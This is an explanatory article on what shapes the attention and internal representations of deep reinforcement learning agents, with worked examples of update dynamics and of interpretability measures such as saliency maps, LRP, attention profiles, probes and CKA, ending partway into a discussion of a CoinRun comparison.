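# Architecture, Learning Algorithm and Reward: What Shapes the Attention and Representations of Reinforcement Learning Agents

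## What are architecture, learning algorithm and reward, and how does each act on the network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and picks an action. It then receives the next observation and a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, but over millions of steps it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, start random and change slightly with each round of training.

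Two agents can finish training with the same score on the same game and still differ internally. One may depend heavily on an object that the other nearly ignores. Researchers look for such differences with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. The agents' hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, may also hold different information about the game, which researchers read out with small classifiers called probes. The main possible causes of these differences are the network's architecture, the learning algorithm that changes its weights, and the reward.

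### The loop and its vocabulary

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: the probability of each action, given what it has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it comes ten steps later (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy.

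A value-based agent learns to estimate the return that would follow each action, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), which learned Atari games from raw pixels in 2013. After each step, DQN adjusts its estimate for the action just taken toward the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Training a neural network on its own estimates easily goes wrong. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) describes two devices that DQN uses to stabilize training. The replay buffer stores past experience, and the algorithm draws its training examples from it so that runs of near-identical frames do not dominate a batch. The target network is a copy of the weights that supplies the next-state estimates and is updated only occasionally.

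A policy-gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities directly. If an action led to a good return, the update makes that action more likely in that state. Raw returns are noisy, so many versions also predict value and judge each action by its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than predicted. These versions are called actor-critic agents because an actor chooses the actions and a critic predicts the value. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization, which limits how far one round of updates can move the policy) are both of this type. They learn from fresh experience and then discard it, whereas DQN's buffer can hold experience from much older policies.

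Besides the reward from the game, an agent can receive an exploration bonus, which is extra reward it generates for itself when it encounters something new or hard to predict. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give their algorithm r + λb at every step, where r is the environment's reward, b is the bonus and the weight λ is 0.03. The algorithm treats this sum like any other reward.

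### "Value-based" does not name a kind of network

The architecture is the network's structure apart from its learned weights: the number of layers, their types and how they are connected. The learning algorithm is the rule that turns experience into weight updates. In principle, an experimenter can change the architecture, the algorithm or the reward while keeping the other two fixed.

The terms "value-based" and "policy-gradient" describe an agent's learning algorithm and don't specify its network architecture. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of their average) on Atari games. All four used the same three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units. Only the output layer differed,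 since DQN outputs value estimates, while A2C and PPO output action probabilities and a single value. Either kind of algorithm can also train a different network, such as a transformer.

The literature often fails to separate the effects of architecture, learning algorithm and reward. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five agents, ranging from a DQN to a PPO agent with a transformer and a novelty bonus. Those two agents differ in all three respects, so no measurement on that pair alone can show which difference mattered.

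The three overlap somewhat, though. The output layer has to fit the algorithm, so switching from DQN to PPO always changes a small part of the network. Beylier and colleagues treat settings such as learning rate and buffer size as part of each algorithm, so they compare algorithms together with their settings. Designers build assumptions into the reward as well as the network. Many Atari agents clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which changes the numbers they learn from but not the game's scoring. Hessel and colleagues point out that in a game whose non-zero rewards all exceed 1, such an agent learns to collect rewards often rather than to collect large ones.

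### What each architecture favours before training

Every design makes some patterns easier to learn than others before any data come in. This is its inductive bias.

A convolutional layer slides small filters, grids of weights a few pixels wide, over the image. Each filter responds only to the patch beneath it, which builds in locality, the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The same filter passes over every patch, so it can detect the pattern it has learned anywhere in the image. Both properties fit a game in which a small ball moves around the screen fairly well. Relating two distant objects is harder, because the network can do it only in deeper layers, where each unit covers more of the screen, or in a fully connected layer at the end.

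A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens, such as image patches, and in each layer any token can attend to any other. For each token, the layer computes attention weights that sum to one and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. The weights depend on what the tokens contain, so the mixing changes from frame to frame, whereas a trained convolutional filter always combines the same neighbours in the same way. The transformer has no built-in notion of distance, so it has to learn from data that adjacent patches tend to be relevant to each other, using codes that mark each token's position.

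Many agents combine convolutional and transformer designs. Pandev's transformer agent first runs the frame through a convolutional encoder, then passes the resulting tokens to four transformer layers. The encoder is biased toward local patterns, while the transformer layers can freely combine information from distant parts of the frame, so "transformer agent" is a slightly loose label.

At each step, a recurrent network combines the new observation with a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the result to the next step. The past has to fit into that list however long the episode is, so the network must learn what to keep. Old information has to survive every update, so the state retains recent events more easily than distant ones. LSTM and GRU, the two standard recurrent designs, have gates that reduce this problem. Malegaonkar and colleagues reserve the word "memory"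 for the hidden state, which influences the agent's next action, to distinguish it from the replay buffer, which is used only for training. Agents without recurrence usually get a simpler substitute. Beylier and colleagues, for example, stack four consecutive frames into one input, so the network can detect which way the ball is moving but receives no older information.

### One update, taken apart

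Suppose the agent is in state s and its network has three outputs, one per action. The plain gradient update changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · J(s)ᵀ · e

Here α is the learning rate, a small step size. The Jacobian J(s) is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. It is a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry gives how much that output would change if that weight increased slightly. The error e is a list of three numbers that give the direction and size of the desired change in each output. Multiplying e by J(s)ᵀ converts these into changes in the weights. A weight changes more if it strongly affects an output with a large error.

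The architecture and the current weights determine J, and the algorithm computes e from the reward. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) splits the policy gradient in the same way, into a Jacobian that depends on the architecture and a remainder that does not.

Take DQN. The agent tries action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The discount is 0.9, the best estimate for the next state is 2, and the current estimate for action 1 is 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the estimate was 0.3 too low. The step gives no evidence about the two untried actions, and DQN leaves their errors at zero:

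e = (0.3, 0, 0)

The algorithm's settings matter here as much as the reward does. Lowering the discount to 0.5 reduces the target to 2.0 and makes the error −0.5, so the same reward in the same network now lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

For a policy gradient, the three outputs are preferences, or logits, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities. Let these be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent again takes action 1, and the advantage is 2. By Li's formula, the error for the chosen action is the advantage times one minus its probability, and the error for every other action is minus the advantage times that action's probability:

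e = (2 × 0.5, −2 × 0.3, −2 × 0.2) = (1.0, −0.6, −0.4)

All three outputs change even though the agent tried only one action, and the errors sum to zero. A policy gradient redistributes preference among the actions without changing the overall level of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A DQN's outputs have to match expected future reward, so two states that call for the same action but are worth 3 and 30 points need different outputs. An actor could give the same output for both. The policy-gradient error also shrinks as the probability of the chosen action approaches 1. If action 1 had already had a probability of 0.95, the same advantage would have produced an error of only 0.1 on its output.

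In an actor-critic agent, the critic's output adds a fourth entry to e. If the actor and critic share their lower layers, as in the A2C and PPO agents of Beylier and colleagues, those layers receive error from both. Such a "policy-gradient" agent is partly a value learner, which makes the contrast with DQN somewhat less clear.

### How an update reaches other states

The update at s changes weights that the network also uses everywhere else. At another state s′ the outputs shift by about J(s′) · Δθ, and putting in the update gives

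change at s′ ≈ α · J(s′) J(s)ᵀ · e

The product J(s′)J(s)ᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much the outputs at the two states depend on the same weights in the same way. An update at s barely changes the outputs at s′ when the kernel is near zero, but when it is large, the update changes them in much the same way as the outputs at s, whether or not that improves them.

A toy example shows how the architecture affects learning. The screen is black except for one lit pixel, the ball, which is on the left in s and on the right in s′. If the network has no hidden layer and a separate weight for each combination of pixel and action, the update at s changes only the weights of the left-hand pixel. The kernel between the two states is therefore zero, and the agent learns nothing about s′. If the network instead slides one small filter per action over the screen and adds up the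 responses, the ball produces the same sum and the same J in both positions, provided it is away from the edges. With the DQN error from above, the value of action 1 then rises by exactly as much at s′ as at s. The reward, algorithm and experience are the same in both cases. Real Atari networks fall between these two cases because their filters are shared across positions, but the fully connected layer after them has separate weights for each position.

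If we keep the convolutional network but change the algorithm, the update still couples the same two states, but it carries (1.0, −0.6, −0.4) instead of (0.3, 0, 0). So the architecture determines how an update spreads, and the training signal (the reward and the error that the algorithm computes from it) determines what spreads. Learning needs both, because an error can change an output only through J, and no architecture learns anything when the error is zero.

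Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived this decomposition for DQN-like algorithms in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, and *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version for a basic policy gradient. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) and *Janus-MOPD* (2026) decompose the training of language models in a similar way, so the decomposition is not limited to game-playing agents.

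Achiam and colleagues also measured the kernel in untrained, fully connected networks, on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated-robot tasks. In deeper networks, an update at one input had a larger effect on other inputs, relative to its effect on the input itself. Width had no clear effect on that ratio. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, commonly had the highest ratios, while networks with sine units learned quickly at the trained input with little effect on others. During training, the estimates of sine networks also moved more directly towards their targets. Despite these advantages, agents generally scored worse with sine units than with ReLU, perhaps because the other settings suited ReLU. The study covered neither convolutional networks nor transformers, so it supports the general principle better than any ranking of the designs that agents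 use on images.

In a common variant of DQN, a single ordinary update changes the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer, according to a 2022 finding by Schaul and colleagues that Tang and Berseth (2024) cite in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. Those changes then affect the targets and action choices of the next update, and Tang and Berseth argue that these side effects compound.

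J depends on the current weights, which past training signals shaped. The kernel stays constant only in an idealised network of infinite width, and even there, as St-Arnaud and colleagues note, the choice and order of training batches change the result. In ordinary networks the training signal can reshape the kernel considerably. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the hidden features of states where an action is possible and those of states where it is not. When they only blocked impossible actions during training, the correlation stayed near 0.8. When they also trained the encoder to predict which actions were possible, it fell to about 0.4. This drop came from the different training error, since the architecture was the same apart from a small extra output layer.

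An algorithm can also counteract the way updates spread. Achiam and colleagues built one that cancels the kernel's effect within each batch. It learned stably with sine units but occasionally diverged with ReLU, so the architecture still mattered. Many agents, including Pandev's, use the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the plain formula only approximates their updates. The division between how updates spread and what spreads holds for one small step of plain gradient descent, but becomes less clear over a long training run.

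### The indirect route: which states the agent visits

So far the state s has simply been there. In practice the agent's behaviour decides which states it learns from, and the reward shapes the behaviour. Let d(s) stand for the share of training examples that come from state s. Averaged over all of them, the effect at s′ is

change at s′ ≈ α · Σ d(s) · J(s′) J(s)ᵀ · e(s)

with the sum over all states s. The reward enters this formula twice, in e and, by way of the policy, in d. The algorithm has a hand in d as well: for A2C and PPO it reflects the current policy, and for DQN it reflects whatever mixture of old and new policies filled the buffer.

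States the agent never visits give no direct signal, so the policy there changes only through the kernel. Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor leading to a staircase, the only place where the action "descend" works. While the agent practises in the corridor, each update makes "right" more likely and "descend" less likely. Because the two places share features, the probability of "descend" at the staircase also falls before the agent has ever reached it. For a softmax policy whose logits are linear in the shared features, they prove that after a number of updates this probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression accumulated so far. The fall comes from the errors in the corridor, the time spent there, and a network that does not keep the two places apart, not from any reward that penalised descending at the staircase.

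An experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues shows that a small change in reward can have a large effect through d. Their agents had to find an invisible path on a grid by trial and error and remember it. The experimenters then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, which leaves the best possible policy unchanged. With this penalty and no exploration bonus, all six architectures ended at a success rate of zero, compared with 6 to 20% without the penalty. The agents ended up staying still. Presumably they reached too few rewarded states for any of the six networks to learn the path, whatever its inductive bias.

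This makes experiments on reward harder to interpret. When agents trained on different rewards attend to different objects, the cause may be the errors they received or the scenes they saw. Beylier and colleagues test all their agents on a fixed set of 50 inputs per environment, which removes differences in the scenes during measurement but not during training. To remove those differences from training too, an experimenter would have to train the agents on the same recorded experience and change only the rewards attached to it.

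## How are attention and representations inside an agent measured?

Researchers can inspect every weight in a standard Atari agent's network, which has well over a million. But they can't tell from the weights alone whether an agent playing Breakout relies on the ball or the bricks, so they use indirect measures. Some measures estimate attention, the share of importance that the agent gives to each part of its input. Others describe a representation, the activations of a hidden layer from which later layers compute actions or values. The attention weights inside a transformer are one way to estimate attention, but a disputed one.

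### Gradients

A gradient map shows how much an output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The researcher picks an output, such as the value a DQN assigns to moving left, runs a frame through the network and computes the derivative of that output with respect to every pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and the output S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is (w₁, w₂). With weights of 3 and 1, the map rates the first pixel three times as important as the second, even in a frame where the first pixel is black (x₁ = 0) and adds nothing to the output. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Raw gradient maps also tend to look speckled, so another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the frame.

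Grad-CAM uses gradients too, but stops at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of feature maps Aᵏ, small grids that record where each learned filter responded. The method first averages the gradient of the output S over the Z cells of each map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps with these averages as weights and sets negative results to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

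Suppose one filter has an average gradient of 2 and responds with strength 3 in some cell, while another has an average gradient of −1 and responds with strength 4. The cell's value is then 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. In the standard Atari network, the grids have 7 × 7 cells for a screen of 84 × 84 pixels, so Grad-CAM can pick out a region of the screen but hardly a ball a few pixels wide.

### Blurring a patch

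Changing a frame along its gradient tends to produce an image that the game would never show. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blur a small patch and measure how the output changes. For a frame I and a blurred copy A, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and M is a mask that fades out with distance from the chosen spot. They use a blur because a plain grey square would introduce edges and colours of its own. The saliency of the spot is half the squared change in the actor's logits. If the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.4 and 0.5, the saliency is ½(1.0² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.58. The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel and enlarge the result to the size of the screen.

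Researchers can make separate attention maps for an actor-critic agent's actor and critic, using the change in the value estimate for the critic's map. The two maps often highlight very different regions. A DQN has only one map, so a comparison between the two agents depends on which actor-critic map the researcher picks.

A change in the logits also doesn't always change behaviour. If a blur raised all three logits by 1, the formula would give 1.5, yet the action probabilities would stay the same. Low saliency can mislead too. As the ball approached, a strong Pong agent seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle, which Greydanus and colleagues attribute to the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But the agent was recurrent and the method blurs only the current frame, so its hidden state could still carry information about the ball from earlier frames.

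### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes the output that the network actually produced and divides it among the units that contributed to it. It works backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above and qᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to it. Every unit passes on all the relevance it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

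The user has to choose what counts as a contribution. For Atari games, Beylier and colleagues use the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive products of activation and weight. If a unit has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed +2, +1 and −1, the first two receive 4 and 2, and the third receives nothing, although it affected the result. In the first layer, they instead divide relevance in proportion to the squared weights. This division does not depend on pixel brightness, so a black pixel can receive as much relevance as a white one.

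### A transformer's own attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, so a researcher only has to read them out. The layer compares a query vector with a key vector for each token, divides the products by the square root of the vectors' length d, and applies softmax:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer usually has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different learned queries and keys. The researcher has to combine their results.

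In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) study simulated driving agents that receive 280 tokens at each step. They average the first attention layer's weights over heads and queries, then add them up by category, such as other vehicles or points on the road. The road has 200 of the 280 tokens, so it would get 71% of the attention if the network spread it evenly. To account for this, the researchers also divide each category's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. One agent gave the road about 52% of its attention, which is 0.73 times its even share.

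A token's effect depends on its content as well as its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.67 adds almost nothing if its content vector is close to zero. In these driving agents, four more attention layers process the mixture before the agent acts, and the first layer's weights don't reflect what happens in those later layers.

### From pixels to objects: the attention profile

A heat map of one frame is hard to compare with another agent's. The attention profile of Beylier and colleagues, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, reduces the maps to one number per object. The calculation has two passes of LRP. The first pass goes from the output back to the last hidden layer and gives each unit a relevance. The researchers keep the smallest set of units that accounts for at least 90% of the total, which saves computing time and removes noise. For each of these units they then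 start again with a relevance of 1 and trace it back to the pixels. The profile value of object o is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

Here X is the set of inputs, k runs over the units kept for input x, Rₖ(x) is unit k's relevance for the output, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the total relevance that unit k passes to the pixels of object o.

A toy network with four units and three objects shows the arithmetic for one input.

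| Unit | Relevance for the output | To the ball | To the paddle | To the bricks | To the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | not traced | not traced | not traced | not traced |

The total relevance is 10. Units A and B account for 80% of it and adding C brings this to 95%, so the calculation drops D. The three objects get

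- ball: 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 3.6
- paddle: 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 2.5
- bricks: 5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0 = 2.3

These are 43%, 30% and 27% of the objects' total of 8.4. The full method averages the values over the same 50 inputs throughout training.

Beylier and colleagues assembled those inputs by drawing three from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents and keeping 50 of the 60. Every object had to be visible and none could overlap, so the profile leaves out some moments that may matter. It also tests DQN agents on scenes that A2C agents reached. In Breakout, the researchers also tried fresh inputs at each measurement. The overall course of attention was similar, but the size of some shifts during training differed for DQN and QR-DQN. The pattern also held with far fewer inputs, though the exact values changed.

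The choice to sum relevance over an object's pixels matters more. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used an earlier version of the profile that averaged over the object's non-zero pixels instead. Suppose a ball covers 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.1 each, and the bricks cover 400 pixels with 0.002 each. By sum, the bricks get twice as much attention as the ball (0.8 against 0.4), whereas by average the ball gets fifty times as much as the bricks. Both measures are legitimate, but the statement "the agent attends mostly to the bricks" is true only by sum. In the later study, doubling the size of the ball in Pong similarly raised its share of attention, even before training. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing different objects.

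Output size also complicates comparisons between algorithms. The relevance in the first pass comes from the network's output, and the formula as written doesn't rescale it to the same total for each input, so inputs with larger outputs count for more. Values and logits can differ in size, so a DQN and an actor may weight the same 50 inputs differently.

Finally, someone has to define the objects beforehand as sets of pixels, so the profile can show attention to the ball but not to its speed or its distance from the paddle.

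### Testing whether groups of profiles differ

To compare, say, ten DQN agents with ten PPO agents, Beylier and colleagues calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of profiles and apply ANOSIM, short for analysis of similarities. ANOSIM replaces the distances with their ranks, starting from 1 for the smallest, and computes

R = (r_B − r_W) / (n(n − 1)/4)

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W the average rank of pairs from the same group and n the number of agents. R is 1 if every pair from different groups lies farther apart than every pair from the same group. It is close to 0 if the grouping makes no difference, and it can be negative.

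For example, two groups of two agents might have distances of 0.10 and 0.11 within the groups and 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15 between them. The average ranks are 1.5 within groups and 4.5 between them, the denominator is 4 × 3/4 = 3, and R = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1. If the distances between the groups were 12, 13, 14 and 15 instead, the ranks and R would be the same. R therefore measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. Agents that differ only slightly can have an R of 1 if training runs within each group give nearly identical profiles. To judge the size of a difference, a reader needs the distances or the profiles themselves.

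To compute the p-value, ANOSIM shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled R is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. Their text correctly gives p = 0.01, but some figure captions give p < 0.01, which is impossible with 99 shuffles. When the test compares more than two groups, a low p-value doesn't show that every pair differs.

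### Measuring what a hidden layer contains

Two agents can have the same attention profile and still use the ball's pixels differently. One may encode where the ball is and the other only whether it is on the left or the right. Researchers measure representations to find such differences in the hidden layers.

To train a probe, the researcher freezes the agent, runs it on frames with known labels (ball moving up or down, for example), and records a layer's activations z. A linear probe then learns weights W and a bias b so that softmax(Wz + b) predicts the label, and the researcher tests it on frames not used in training. If the probe scores 95% where guessing would give 50%, the layer contains the ball's direction in an easily readable form. The probe has to be simple, because a large one could work out the label from almost any representation of the screen. Even a simple probe shows only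 that the layer contains the information, which the agent's output layer may never use.

Probes look for facts that the researcher thought of in advance. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compare two whole layers, and neither requires labels. Both need the responses of the two networks to the same frames. RSA calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of frames, does the same in the other network, and correlates the two lists of distances. Linear CKA uses

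CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations that have one row per frame and one column per unit, with each column's mean subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

A simple example has three frames, with the ball on the left, in the centre and on the right, and layers of a single unit. Agent A's unit has activations (1, 0, −1) and agent B's has (−3, 0, 3). Their CKA is 1 because the measure ignores overall scale and sign. For larger layers it also ignores rotations, which helps because two training runs rarely encode the same feature in the same unit. Agent C's unit has activations (1, −2, 1) and distinguishes the centre from the sides. The product of A's and C's columns is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 = 0, so their CKA is 0. RSA gives −1 for this pair because the two frames that are farthest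 apart for A (left and right) are identical for C. The choice of measure can therefore affect the conclusion. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so two layers can score high and still encode a small object such as the ball differently.

Feature rank estimates how many independent directions a layer uses. One common version takes the table of activations for many frames, computes its singular values (the strength of each direction, from strongest to weakest), and counts how many of the largest are needed to reach 99% of their sum. For singular values of 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, the first two give 90% and the first three 99.5%, so the rank is 3, even though the layer may have hundreds of units. A falling rank means the network represents its frames with fewer distinctions, but it doesn't show which distinctions disappeared, and a high rank may just reflect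 noise.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer back, and compared the new maps with the originals. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM.

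The results were less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the bird was still visible in the saliency map because its outline came from the input image. The map's signed values, however, no longer correlated with those of the original map. A convincing saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the method works.

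*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to the saliency maps of an image transformer. Adebayo and colleagues studied classifiers rather than agents, and they did not test the version of LRP used for the attention profile. That version would be worth testing separately because it discards negative contributions, which is similar to what Guided Backpropagation does.

Beylier and colleagues reply that their inputs are fixed, so any change in the profile during training must come from the weights. This rules out the worst case, in which the profile reflects only the image, but it doesn't show that the profile gives each object the right share.

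As another safeguard, they repeat the main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. The broad patterns held, but the amounts differed. For instance, SmoothGrad assigned the bricks more importance in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. These alternatives measure something slightly different from LRP, because they capture the effect of pixels on the last hidden layer as a whole, without weighting its units by their relevance for the output. In the Pong variants, they put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. Beylier and colleagues take LRP's stronger focus on objects as support for using it, but a method that merely traced outlines would also favour objects. The agreement between LRP and blurring on the broad patterns is more persuasive, since blurring doesn't rely on gradients or propagation rules.

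### Do the maps explain behaviour?

A saliency map can depend on the agent's weights and still lead researchers to a wrong explanation of its behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Of these claims, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only 3 (7%) were accompanied by further experimental evidence.

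Atrey and colleagues tested some claims based on saliency maps on A2C agents, using versions of Atari games in which they could alter the game state. A well-known strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency did not reliably move with the tunnel and seemed to depend on the location on the screen.

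In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues made the score reset at intervals, jump randomly, stay fixed or count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the saliency of the score over time was almost the same in each case. So the agent did react to the score, but the maps could not show how. A third hypothesis, that enemies become more salient as they approach, failed because the data showed no such correlation. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. They used one learning algorithm and two games, so their results don't show how often interpretations of saliency maps are wrong in general. Still, it is a problem that published interpretations are rarely tested, whatever the true error rate.

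Beylier and colleagues include two behavioural tests. In Breakout, they change the colour of the bricks and calculate the relative change in reward, (r_changed − r_normal)/r_normal, where −1 means near-total failure. As a control, they recolour a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall. Agents that attended heavily to the bricks also had the largest relative drops in reward when the bricks changed colour. In a Pong variant with two balls, they set up 100 trials in which the agent can reach only one ball, and count which one it chooses. The Pong test is more informative because it presents an ordinary choice within the game. New brick colours create images the agent never met in training, so a failure shows that the agent is sensitive to the bricks' appearance but not what it uses them for.

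### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute about attention weights began in language processing. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that learned attention weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. This can happen when two tokens carry the same content, because a layer can then shift weight from one to the other without changing the mixture.

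Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as if they could vary independently of the parameters that compute them. A trained network might never produce the alternative weights. Even if several sets of weights yield the same prediction, the actual set can still be one valid explanation. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both positions rest mainly on experiments rather than theory, and other researchers have argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task.

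A more recent reason to interpret attention weights cautiously comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies language models told not to produce a certain word. The attention weights measured at the moment of decision did not separate success from failure. The share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

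Benabdelouahad and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking only whether a change in reward changes the attention weights. They don't claim that the weights explain the agent's driving, which is reasonable and makes their measurements easier to defend. But if one agent gives more weight to nearby cars than another agent does, its decisions don't necessarily depend more on those cars.

### When the instrument depends on the architecture

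Architectures are hard to compare when a measure works for only one of them, a problem that the usual debate about saliency doesn't cover. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, and attention weights need an attention layer. Suppose a study uses Grad-CAM for a convolutional agent and attention weights for a transformer agent, and finds that the transformer's attention is more spread out. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can leave much of the map blank, whereas softmax gives every token at least a little weight. Grad-CAM also depends on which output the researcher chose, while the attention weights are the same for all outputs. The two maps could look different even if they came from the same agent, so the study would not show whether the architecture or the measure caused the difference.

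Using the same method for both agents helps, but doesn't remove the problem. Adebayo and colleagues took one random 3 × 3 filter, summed its positive responses over an image, and computed the gradient. The result looked like the output of an edge detector. The filter's units are all on or all off within a uniform area, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient, but the pattern of active units changes at an edge. The map therefore outlined objects because the network was convolutional, even though it had learned nothing. With LRP, the usual rules assume fixed weights between units. Attention weights change with the input, so the researcher has to add a rule for the attention-based agent that the convolutional agent doesn't need.

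Measures of representation have similar limits. A layer of 64 units can't have a feature rank above 64, however rich its input, and a probe on a wider layer receives more inputs. CKA can compare layers of different widths, but researchers still have to decide which layer of a transformer corresponds to the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network.

Blurring and behavioural tests need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they apply equally to both designs. The researcher still has to rescale the outputs, because doubling a network's outputs quadruples its saliency under the squared formula. The size of the blur also matters, because the blurred region may fall inside one of the transformer's image patches or span several. Beylier and colleagues mostly avoid these problems in their comparison of algorithms because the network is the same up to the output layer. A study that varies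 the architecture can't avoid them this way, and it should at least measure the untrained networks too, to find out how much of the difference existed before training.

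## Can the comparison of five agents on CoinRun separate architecture from reward?

In May 2025, Pandev compared five agents on the platform game CoinRun and concluded that curiosity, transformers and the type of learning algorithm all shape what an agent attends to. The agents differ in architecture, algorithm and reward, but the study can't show which of these matters most, mainly because it doesn't include a transformer without an exploration bonus.

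### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest fair design changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. To test architecture, a researcher trains a convolutional network and a transformer with the same algorithm, reward and settings. In a factorial design, the researcher trains every combination of the factors, such as both networks with and without a reward bonus. This takes more runs, but it also shows whether the effect of one factor depends on the other.

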